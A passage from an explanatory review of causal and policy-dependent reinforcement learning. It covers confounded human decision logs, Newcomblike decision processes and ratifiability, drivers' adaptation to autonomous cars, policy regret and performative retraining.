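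The physician example meets this condition only because mood and wealth change at random between visits, which is unrealistic for wealth. If a poor patient stayed poor, each visit would reveal a little more about the patient's wealth, and the agent would have to remember past advice and outcomes, as in a POMDP.

POMDP planning does not help without the additional observation. Zhang and Bareinboim also tested an experimental agent that used a POMDP planner, and its cumulative reward was again about 12,160. Because mood and wealth are redrawn at each visit, the patient's history contains no clue about their current values, and the agent can learn about them only from the physician's intention.

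All of these models treat the physician as part of the environment, so hidden information alone is not a reason to model the human as a second decision-maker. But the agent has to see the human's intention before it acts.

### Why logged human decisions mislead

Many agents learn from logs of human decisions instead of watching a human in real time. A learner that doesn't account for hidden information uses an action's average outcome in the log to predict what will happen when it takes that action itself. In symbols, it uses E[Y | s, x] in place of E[Y | s, do(x)]. The two are equal if the human's choices depended only on what the log contains, but otherwise they can differ widely. In the physician's log, 25% of patients with a low steroid level would be healthy with the drug and 25% without it. If all patients with a low steroid level were given the drug, 55% would be healthy, and the figure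 would be the same if none were.

In that case both treatments look equally bad, so the error does not change their ranking. Bareinboim and colleagues chose payouts for a second version of the casino so that the error does change the ranking. Gamblers who pick machine 1 win 40% of the time, and those who pick machine 2 win 15%. If somebody else assigns the machines at random, machine 1 pays 35% of the time and machine 2 pays 37.5%. A learner that chooses by the win rates in the log would therefore always play machine 1, the worse machine. A longer log would only make it more confident in that choice, because the error doesn't come from having too few records.

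The same thing can happen in medicine. Bareinboim and colleagues describe physicians who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. These patients are better nourished and would have recovered anyway, so the drug looks more effective in the records than it is.

Imitating the human does not avoid the problem. Suppose the physician always chose the better treatment in the table. At a low steroid level, the physician would give the drug to half of the patients and get 0.85. An agent that sees only the steroid level would learn to give the drug half of the time, but to the wrong patients as often as to the right ones, and would get 0.55. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual guarantees for imitation assume that expert and imitator observe the same things. It gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway, which does not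 show the brake lights that the human drivers reacted to.

The ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing recommends programmes to its drivers to help them complete more orders, but drivers also respond to special events and other things that the company's logs omit. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes an early industrial attempt to deal with such hidden influences. Shang and colleagues used the logs to build a simulator for training a new recommendation policy. The simulator contained one learned policy for the company, one for the drivers and a third that stood in for the hidden influences. In a field test in three cities, drivers who received the new recommendations completed 11.74% more orders and earned 8.71% more than drivers under the company's existing policy. Shang and colleagues also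 compared their method with one that ignores hidden influences, but only in simulators, so the field test does not show how much of the improvement came from modelling those influences.

Wang and colleagues go further and use the logged human choice as a clue. Their *super reinforcement learning* seeks a policy ν(a | s, a′), which gives the probability of action a when the situation is s and the human recommends a′. This is the counterfactual agent, except that it has to learn from a log. That is difficult because the logged action is always the one the human chose, so the log contains no cases in which the human recommends one action and somebody carries out another.

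To fill this gap, Wang and colleagues need two additional variables that are related to the hidden fact. One, W, must not be affected by the action, and the other, Z, must not affect the reward directly. For patients who control their own deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses to parts of the brain, the hidden fact might be the patient's mental state. W could then be the patient's anxiety rating from a questionnaire before treatment, and Z the patient's medical history. The method has two steps:

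1. Use Z to find a function q(W, a, s) that predicts the reward of action a correctly on average, whatever the value of the hidden fact.
2. Average q(W, a, s) over the logged cases in which the human chose a′. The result estimates the reward of doing a when the human recommends a′, even if a and a′ differ.

The conditions on W and Z involve the hidden fact, so researchers cannot confirm them from the log alone and have to argue for them from knowledge of the subject.

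The evidence from real records is modest. Wang and colleagues applied the method to 13,011 deteriorating patients in 48 British hospitals, where doctors decided whether to recommend intensive care. They estimated that 88.7% of patients would survive for seven days under the policy that used the doctor's recommendation, compared with 88.2% under a policy based on the recorded patient data alone. The standard errors were about 0.3 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. The estimate also relies on the method's assumptions, because nobody treated patients according to either policy.

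On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the two kinds of policy performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues found that the recorded data predicted the clinicians' actions with over 99% accuracy. The clinicians' choices therefore revealed almost nothing that was not already in the records, so the agent could drop their advice without loss. Designers could run the same check before deciding whether to keep a human involved. If the agent's data fail to predict some of the human's choices, the human may be using hidden information or may just be inconsistent, and designers can only distinguish the two by looking at outcomes.

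### What if the adviser reacts?

All of these results assume that the human's decision rule stays the same. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* relies on this assumption when it shows that the value of each combination of intended and actual treatment is the same at every step. But a physician would probably notice if every recommendation led to the opposite treatment, and might then start making recommendations differently.

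Suppose the physician still believes in the original choices and starts recommending the opposite of the treatment they want. The agent reverses the recommendation, and the patient receives the treatment the physician wanted. At a low steroid level, the expected reward falls from 0.85 to 0.25, below the 0.55 that the agent would get by ignoring the physician.

This can happen even if the physician isn't devious. A conscientious physician might see that patients do better under the opposite treatment and start recommending the right one. The agent would reverse that recommendation too and again get 0.25. A third physician might become careless because nobody follows the recommendations. If they became random, reversing them would yield 0.55, and the agent could no longer get any information from them.

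A version of this problem arises in super reinforcement learning as soon as the agent is deployed. The log contains decisions that people expected to take effect, but the deployed agent receives recommendations that it may overrule. Doctors may use a different rule for recommending intensive care when they are advising a computer than when their decision determines whether the patient gets a bed.

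In each case the human's rule now depends on the agent's policy, so the human is no longer oblivious. The counterfactual agent can tolerate some of this dependence. If the physician switches to the better treatment in a random fraction k of cases, reversing the advice at a low steroid level yields 0.85 − 0.6k, which is more than the 0.55 from ignoring the physician as long as k is below one half. Above one half, the agent would do better to follow the advice, but it would discover this only if it kept learning after deployment.

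## What goes wrong when people respond to the agent's policy and not only to its actions?

A physician who changes their recommendations because the agent keeps reversing them is responding to the agent's policy. Drivers can also respond to a self-driving car's policy, and Bell and colleagues use this case to show how a sound trial can mislead a manufacturer. Suppose the manufacturer tests a careful and an aggressive driving style by having the car pick one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same every day. The careful style presumably leads to far fewer accidents and adds only a little travel time, so the manufacturer decides to sell a car that always drives carefully.

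Once these cars are common, drivers learn from the news or from experience that the cars rarely take risks. So they cut in front of them and ignore their right of way. Journeys then take much longer than on the careful days of the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it never tested what happens when everyone knows that the car is always careful.

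### What drivers do around driverless cars

To test whether drivers respond to a car's reputation, an experimenter has to keep the car's behaviour the same and change only what drivers believe about it. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, did this on a Dutch road with 18 drivers. The participants met the same test car, driven by the same professional, with and without a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. They were willing to pull out at a shorter distance in front of the supposedly driverless car, although for safety they only signalled by hand when they would no longer pull out. They also left less room after overtaking it. Favourable information about the car's behaviour also led to closer interactions.

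Drivers can also learn which style a recognizable group of cars follows. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers …*, put 95 people in a simulator. When all the recognizable driverless cars drove aggressively, participants left larger gaps when pulling out in front of them than when some or all drove defensively. The gaps they left in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic showed no such difference.

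In an earlier simulator trial, however, reported in TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), 60 British drivers accepted gaps of about the same size in front of driverless and human-driven cars. TRL attributed this to drivers having too little experience of driverless cars to treat them differently.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings from autonomous cars operated by Waymo. When drivers cut in front of a Waymo, the median gap was 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at a similar speed.

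This fits Bell and colleagues' account but doesn't establish it. A Waymo leaves more room ahead of itself, which may give other drivers different opportunities to cut in. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were also typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for those who cut in front of human-driven cars, and a car that is pulling away needs less room. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymos. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) classified Waymos as cooperative more often than human-driven cars, but they warn that the same dataset contains inaccuracies.

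Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the cars deliberately, or may have learned that the cars brake smoothly and reliably. In both cases the drivers are responding to how the cars generally behave.

People also differ in how they respond. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of a defensive driverless car than of a human driver, while moderate and defensive drivers were not. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) found in a virtual-reality experiment with 36 people that pedestrians jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles.

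Waymo has meanwhile been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. A Waymo director said that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. Some drivers still count on the cars' caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a driver who told her TikTok followers that she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop.

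### A decision process that includes the policy

To model such cases, Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, or NDP. It has the same parts as an MDP, except that the transition function and the reward function take the policy as an additional input:

P(s′ | s, a, π) and r(s, a, s′, π)

This makes an NDP a formal model of a policy-dependent environment. On the narrow road, the driver's rule becomes μ(h | s, a, π). An NDP does not restrict how people respond to π. Game-theoretic models usually assume a best response, but Bell and colleagues doubt that people reason rationally about rare disasters such as car crashes, and expect them to rely on a simplified picture of the car's policy.

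The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the opaque box contains, yet players whom the predictor expected to two-box get at most $1,000.

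Bell and colleagues turn this into a bandit. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not which action the agent will happen to pick. The opaque box is worth 10 if it is full, which happens with probability p, and the transparent box is worth 5. The expected rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 10p + 5

Two-boxing is worth 5 more for every p. The value of the whole policy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

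V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

This rises with p, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Bell and colleagues compare two-boxing to a driving manoeuvre that lets others cut in at no risk. If two-boxing stands for careful driving, the middle row represents the manufacturer's trial, in which the car earns 10 on careful days and 5 on assertive days. The manufacturer therefore makes the car drive carefully every day and expects it to earn 10. The car earns 5, whereas one that always drove assertively would have earned 10.

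The result depends on the predictor responding to the agent's probabilities. Suppose it instead guessed each choice with 90% accuracy, whatever policy the agent followed. One-boxing would then earn 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and two-boxing would earn 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6. These values don't change with p, so the problem would be an ordinary MDP and a standard learner would find that one-boxing is better. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for artificial agents, because these agents can randomize each choice while their probabilities remain predictable, for instance from the source code.

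### Why the usual equations fail

Standard reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman optimality equation*. It states that the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The Newcomb bandit has one state and no future, so the equation reduces to V = max(value of one-boxing, value of two-boxing). The best policy, always one-boxing, has a value of 10 but violates the equation, because two-boxing would be worth 15 once the agent always one-boxes. Always two-boxing has a value of 5 and satisfies the equation, because one-boxing would be worth 0 once the agent always two-boxes. The only policy that satisfies the equation is therefore the worst one. Policy iteration, which switches to the action with the highest value, would go from the best policy to the worst in one step and stay there.

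The slope of V(p) shows what the equation leaves out. If the agent one-boxes slightly more often, two things change:

- *Direct effect:* The agent gives up the transparent box more often, which costs 5 per unit of p.
- *Effect through the prediction:* The opaque box is full more often, which adds 10 per unit of p whichever action the agent takes.

The total is +5. An algorithm that compares actions under a fixed policy counts only the −5. This is enough in an MDP, where the second effect is zero.

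NDPs lack other guarantees too. In some NDPs, unlike in any MDP, every optimal policy randomizes. If the rewards don't change continuously with the policy, there may be no optimal policy. The best policy can also depend on which states the agent is likely to start in.

### Which policies can a learner settle on?

A driver who plans to give way can ask whether giving way is still the best move once everyone expects it. Philosophers call a decision *ratifiable* if the act it leads to still looks best given that the person has made it. Bell and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning by treating the policy as the decision and each action as an act. Let q_π(a | s) be the true value of action a in state s when the agent follows π and the environment responds to π.

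- A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest q_π of all available actions.
- A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same q_π, even if some action it never takes would be better.

In the Newcomb bandit, only "always two-box" is strongly ratifiable. Every policy that never randomizes, including "always one-box", is weakly ratifiable, because it takes only one action in each state, so there is nothing to compare.

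Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns *value-based* learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action and use the estimates to choose. Under two assumptions, such a learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. The first is that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of choosing an action with (nearly) the highest estimated value approaches 1. The second is that, if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy.

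The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learner's policy converges to π, and π takes action a with positive probability although action b is worth d more under π.
2. The estimates converge to the true values under π, so the estimate for b eventually exceeds the estimate for a by nearly d.
3. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes a with a probability that shrinks to zero.
4. This contradicts the assumption that π takes a with positive probability.

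In the Newcomb bandit, a learner of this kind can therefore only converge to the worst policy. More data or a better function approximator would not help, because the estimates are already correct. A learner that stops exploring may not have accurate values for actions it no longer tries, so the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. It could keep one-boxing because it has never learned that two-boxing would give a reward of 15, but in another problem it could equally get stuck on a bad policy.

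Ratifiable policies can be good or bad. Bell and colleagues describe an agent playing a coordination game against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy. Each player receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. Their values are 2, 1 and 2/3, so a learner that settles on a policy may find the best one or one worth a third as much.

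In another example, the optimal policy is not even weakly ratifiable. With p as the probability of the first action, the rewards are 1 − 100(p − ½)² for the first action and −100(p − ½)² for the second. The first action always earns 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall as p moves away from ½. The optimal p is 0.505, and a value-based learner cannot stay there because it keeps shifting towards the first action.

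### When learning never settles

Every NDP whose rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. A simple case is *Death in Damascus*. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and goes to the city where it expects the agent to be. It knows the agent's probabilities but not the final choice. The agent receives 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it stays in Damascus with probability p, then staying is worth 10(1 − p), fleeing is worth 10p, and the policy is worth

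p · 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 10p = 20p(1 − p)

The maximum is 5, at p = ½. This is also the only ratifiable policy, since at any other p one city is safer than the other.

An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except with a small probability ε, when it tries something else. It cannot choose two actions with equal probability, so it cannot converge here. It stays in one city until that city's estimate falls below the other's, then moves. Even if it spends half its days in each city over the years, its choice on any given day is predictable, so with ε = 0.01 it earns about 0.2 per day instead of 5.

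A *softmax* learner can do better. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature that falls over time. As β falls, the learner goes from choosing almost at random to almost always taking the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues simulated it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. Death is in Aleppo with the same probability that the agent goes there, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each cooling schedule. The learner reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed if it fell too fast.

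Slow cooling does not always make the policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor problem*, which has three actions in a cycle. Each action gives more reward the more often the agent takes the next one, somewhat as in rock-paper-scissors. When all three probabilities are close to one third, there is also a bonus that is larger for actions the agent already takes more often. The only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mix, but near that mix the bonus makes the slightly favoured action look best, so the learner moves away. Bell and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the policy of a softmax learner that cools to zero almost surely does not converge.

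The same problem seems to arise in a game with less contrived rewards. In "loss-averse" rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between moves, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture that not even the long-run share of each move converges. Under conditions that cover ε-greedy learners, these shares can converge in a bandit only if all moves that keep a positive share are equally good when each is the only move the agent plays.

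Researchers could avoid these problems by estimating the value of policies instead of actions. In the Newcomb bandit, a learner that compared V(0) = 5 with V(1) = 10 would choose correctly. But the agent would have to follow each policy long enough for people to respond to it, and there are far more policies than actions. Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this would be.

### Decision theories for an agent inside its environment

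Agent foundations, a field that studies what ideal agents would be like, starts from the premise that a real agent is *embedded*, or part of the world it acts on, so other parts of the world can contain information about it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) models this with a hidden state s that affects both the agent's action a and its next observation e. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. For the car, s could be what drivers expect.

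When an embedded agent considers an action, it has to decide whether to treat the action as evidence about s:

- *Evidential decision theory* does so. It predicts e using P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the action.
- *Causal decision theory* does not. It uses P(s), because the action cannot change what is already in the box. This corresponds to the do(a) of causal inference.

Value-based learners in an NDP essentially make the causal comparison, because they compare actions while holding fixed the current policy and people's response to it.

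Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to sequences of decisions. The evidential theory then has two versions, because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state. The causal theory has only one, because it treats the agent's actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about that state.

They test the theories on variants of Newcomb's problem and on a case where evidential reasoning goes wrong, in which a parasite makes people more inclined to pet cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so an evidential agent refuses. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

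| Problem | Next action as evidence | Whole policy as evidence | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign; one box | Don't sign; one box | Sign; one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look inside | Don't look; one box | Don't look; one box | Indifferent to looking; two boxes |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten with a doctor | See doctor; don't pet | No doctor; don't pet | See doctor; pet |

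The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract then causes the predictor to fill the box. A manufacturer could similarly commit publicly to a less yielding car before drivers form their expectations. In the last row, the agent that uses its whole policy as evidence skips the doctor because it plans not to pet any kitten it meets and takes this plan as a sign that it is healthy.

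These theories let an agent plan for a predictor without first losing money to it many times, but they assume the agent already has an accurate model of the hidden state and of how that state relates to its own actions. The model must give every possible action a positive probability, or the agent could not condition on taking it. Designers also have to choose which uncertainties belong in s and which are plain chance, and the causal agent's decision can depend on that choice. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer, because the causal one does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential one does badly in the kitten example.

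### Putting the predicted policy into the state

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their uncertainty with a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possibilities and judges each policy by the worst expected result among them. A *supra-POMDP* is a POMDP with this kind of uncertainty. To represent a predictor, its state contains the policy that the predictor expects, together with the observations so far. The agent cannot see the prediction. The model works as follows:

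1. At the start, the predictor may expect any policy, and the model assigns no probabilities to these predictions.
2. As long as the agent acts as predicted, observations follow the rules of the problem for that prediction.
3. If the agent departs from the prediction, the model treats this as a logical contradiction. That branch ends and adds nothing to the agent's loss.

In Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. If an agent one-boxes and the predictor expected this, its loss is 0. If the predictor expected two-boxing, the result is a contradiction, which also counts as a loss of 0, so the worst case for one-boxing is 0. The worst case for two-boxing is a loss of 1, which occurs when the predictor expected it. A learner that includes this model among its hypotheses must therefore converge to one-boxing to keep its regret low.

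In an ordinary POMDP, the starting probabilities cannot depend on the agent's policy. The supra-POMDP instead assigns no probabilities to the predictions and uses contradictions to rule out wrong ones.

The supra-POMDP also gives the right answer in a blackmail problem where evidential decision theory fails. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. He sends the letter if there are no termites and the agent would pay, or if there are termites and the agent would refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But neither policy affects the chance of termites, so a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, while refusing costs $10,000. The best policy in the supra-POMDP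 is to refuse.

The method fails in some cases. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to take that box alone. The best policy is to do that. But in the worst case the predictor expects the agent to take both, and leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction. The guarantee for supra-POMDPs requires a condition called *pseudocausality*, which rules out such cases. Roughly, a bad policy must differ from the best one in at least one situation that can arise under the bad policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent can contradict the prediction, and over enough episodes the best policy in the supra-POMDP is again the right one.

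Drivers can create the same gap. If every driver always goes first because they expect the car to give way, the car may never be in a situation where they could see that it would not yield.

Supra-POMDPs quickly become very large, as do ordinary POMDPs whose states contain policies. They also need a rule for how people respond to each predicted policy, and nobody has measured such a rule for drivers.

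### How much do people need to know?

Newcomb's predictor knows the agent's policy, but people rarely know any agent's policy exactly. A driver, for example, may have read one article about driverless cars and encountered a dozen of them. Policy-dependence might therefore seem to be a philosophical concern with little practical importance.

But people can respond to a policy without knowing it exactly. Bell and colleagues point out that an observer can estimate how likely an agent is to take each action by watching what it does. Everitt and colleagues argue that a predictor need not be much better than random to matter if the stakes are high enough. Their examples are employers who judge whether an employee is trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend.

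The Newcomb bandit shows how much knowledge is enough. Suppose the chance that the opaque box is full is c + kp, where k measures how closely the prediction follows the agent's policy. Exact knowledge means k = 1 and c = 0, and an oblivious predictor has k = 0. The value of the policy becomes

V(p) = 10(c + kp) + 5(1 − p) = 10c + 5 + (10k − 5)p

The best policy is to one-box if k is above ½ and to two-box if k is below ½. With k = 0.3, people respond to the policy, but an ordinary learner still learns the best one. In general, one-boxing is better when k exceeds the value of the transparent box divided by that of the opaque box. With Nozick's amounts, this threshold is 0.001, which corresponds to a predictor that is right 50.05% of the time. Partial knowledge is always enough to make the environment policy-dependent, but whether this changes what the agent should do depends on the amounts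 in the boxes.

Real people have changed their behavior even when they knew little about the agent. In Soni and colleagues' field test, a sticker and a fake sensor were enough to produce an effect. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied games that people played only once, so they could not learn a particular agent's habits. Participants knew only that developers were building the agent to reason in a similar way to humans. Americans cooperated with it less than with other people, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. A manufacturer that measured k in one country could therefore have the wrong value for another.

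TRL's null result suggests that k is small while an agent is new. Manufacturers usually run trials at that stage, so a trial can correctly find that people ignore the agent's policy and still poorly predict what will happen once a million cars are on the road. Randomizing by day, as in Bell and colleagues' example, makes the prediction worse because drivers can't connect a style with the car. A better trial would assign one style to each town, tell residents which it is, and let them get used to it before measuring anything. This would compare V(0) with V(1) directly, but each town would provide only one data point, and drivers might change their behaviour again whenever the manufacturer updated the cars.

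## Can an agent keep learning while people adjust to it?

An agent can keep learning while people adjust to it if they forget its old behaviour or respond only mildly to changes in its policy. Without such a limit, no learning algorithm can guarantee good results. The usual measure of success leaves out how people would have responded to a different policy, so researchers need a measure that includes this to prove either claim.

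### Two kinds of regret

Suppose the car meets the same driver every day on the narrow road. The driver remembers only the last encounter and is friendly if the car yielded then. The car's rewards are:

| Last encounter | Reward for yielding now | Reward for pushing now |
|---|---|---|
| The car yielded | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The car pushed | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Pushing pays 0.2 more in both rows. But a car that always pushes earns 0.3 per encounter, and one that always yields earns 0.6.

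Regret compares an agent's total reward with that of the best fixed action. Let rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the reward in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. Arora and colleagues contrast two definitions, given here for rewards instead of losses:

Standard regret = max over y of Σ [rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)]

Policy regret = max over y of Σ [rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)]

Standard regret changes the current action but keeps the history the agent actually produced. Arora and colleagues object that this describes an impossible situation where the other party reacts to one series of actions while the agent plays another. Policy regret changes the history as well. The two are equal if the other party ignores past actions. In both cases the aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

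A car that always pushes has no standard regret, because yielding after a push would have earned it only 0.1. Its policy regret is 0.3 per round. A car that always yields has no policy regret, but its standard regret is 0.2 per round. In general, each yield lowers the immediate reward by 0.2 and raises the next one by 0.5. Leaving aside the first round, standard regret is therefore 0.2 times the number of yields, and policy regret is 0.3 times the number of pushes. They cannot both be sublinear, so a designer who uses the wrong measure will prefer the wrong car.

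*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts can occur. It also proves that they disappear if both parties use learning algorithms that have sublinear standard regret and make choices that shift little when a few of the other party's recent actions change. A single push turns the friendly driver hostile, so they do not meet the second condition.

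Given the length of the driver's memory, the car could include the remembered actions in the state and solve an ordinary MDP. It would then yield whenever γ was above 0.4, because 0.5γ would exceed 0.2. But a memory of 20 encounters requires 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

### Why batches work

Some people may never forgive a bad first impression. Arora and colleagues use an extreme version of this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The opponent picks an action that the agent has probability p of taking in the first round. If the agent takes it, the agent loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, so it can't correct the mistake after discovering it. Otherwise, it loses nothing in later rounds. Over T rounds, the expected policy regret is about pT, and with two actions the opponent can always find one with p of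 at least ½. Standard regret is zero because all actions are equally good in any one round.

If people remember at most the last m rounds, a simple change to an ordinary bandit algorithm is enough:

1. The algorithm picks an action.
2. The agent repeats that action for τ rounds, which form a batch.
3. The algorithm receives the average reward of the batch, as if the batch had been a single round.

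Only the first m rounds of a batch depend on what the agent did before it. After that, people respond as they would if the agent had always taken this action. The friendly driver has m = 1, and the average rewards are:

| Batch length | Yield, after yielding | Push, after yielding | Yield, after pushing | Push, after pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
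| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With batches of two, yielding already looks better than pushing, whatever came before. With batches of ten, the averages are close to the true long-run values of 0.6 and 0.3.

Arora and colleagues prove that, if τ is larger than m, policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where R(J) is the original algorithm's standard regret over J rounds. The first term grows with τ because longer batches give the algorithm fewer results to learn from. The second counts the m distorted rounds in each of the T/τ batches, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. For a standard bandit algorithm, R(J) grows like √J. The best batch length then grows like T^(1/3) and policy regret like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that means batches of 100 and an average loss of 0.01 per round, ten times the loss against people who ignore the past.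 The agent does not have to know m, but if drivers remember a crash for the next 10,000 encounters, batches of 100 are useless.

Better algorithms cannot improve much on this rate. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for unbounded losses, and *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) extended it to bounded losses, up to logarithmic factors. Both results concern an agent that incurs a penalty whenever it changes its action, which amounts to facing an opponent with a one-round memory. The penalty slows learning because the agent can find out whether another action is better only by switching to it. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives the optimal rate as (T/log T)^(2/3).

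In problems with many states, the agent has to compare whole policies, and it is no longer enough for the opponent to have a short memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study an opponent who chooses a policy for each episode in response to the agent's policies. If the opponent's way of responding can change over time, the number of episodes the agent needs can grow exponentially with episode length. Even if it never changes, the opponent's responses to different policies may be unrelated, so the agent has to try every policy. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain regret that grows like √T by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies.

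### Retraining until nothing changes

Developers often deal with changes in people's behaviour by retraining the agent on recent data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) analyses when this works. As in Bell and colleagues' decision processes, the transition function P_π and the reward function r_π depend on the deployed policy π, so each policy creates its own MDP, M(π).

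Let V(π′, π) be the return of policy π′ in the environment M(π), where people behave as they do when the agent follows π. There are two ways for a policy to be "best":

- π is *performatively optimal* if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′. No other policy would earn more once people had responded to it.
- π is *performatively stable* if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′. No other policy would earn more while people still responded to π.

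Stability is closely related to ratifiability, and in the Newcomb bandit the only stable policy is the worst one. In other problems, the stable policy can be nearly as good as the optimal one. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, with their parameter set to 0.2, an agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b. Since b is better whenever θ is above zero, the only stable policy is θ = 0, which has an expected reward of 0.5. The optimal policy is θ = ¼, which has an expected reward of 0.525.

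*Repeated retraining* deploys a policy, collects data on how people respond, finds the best policy for that environment and deploys it. A policy that stops changing is stable by definition, but the policy may never stop changing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it. Suppose the app predicts congestion on a side road on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is above ½, everyone avoids the road and congestion is 0. Otherwise everyone takes it and congestion is 1. An app that retrains on the latest data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses the same mathematical example.

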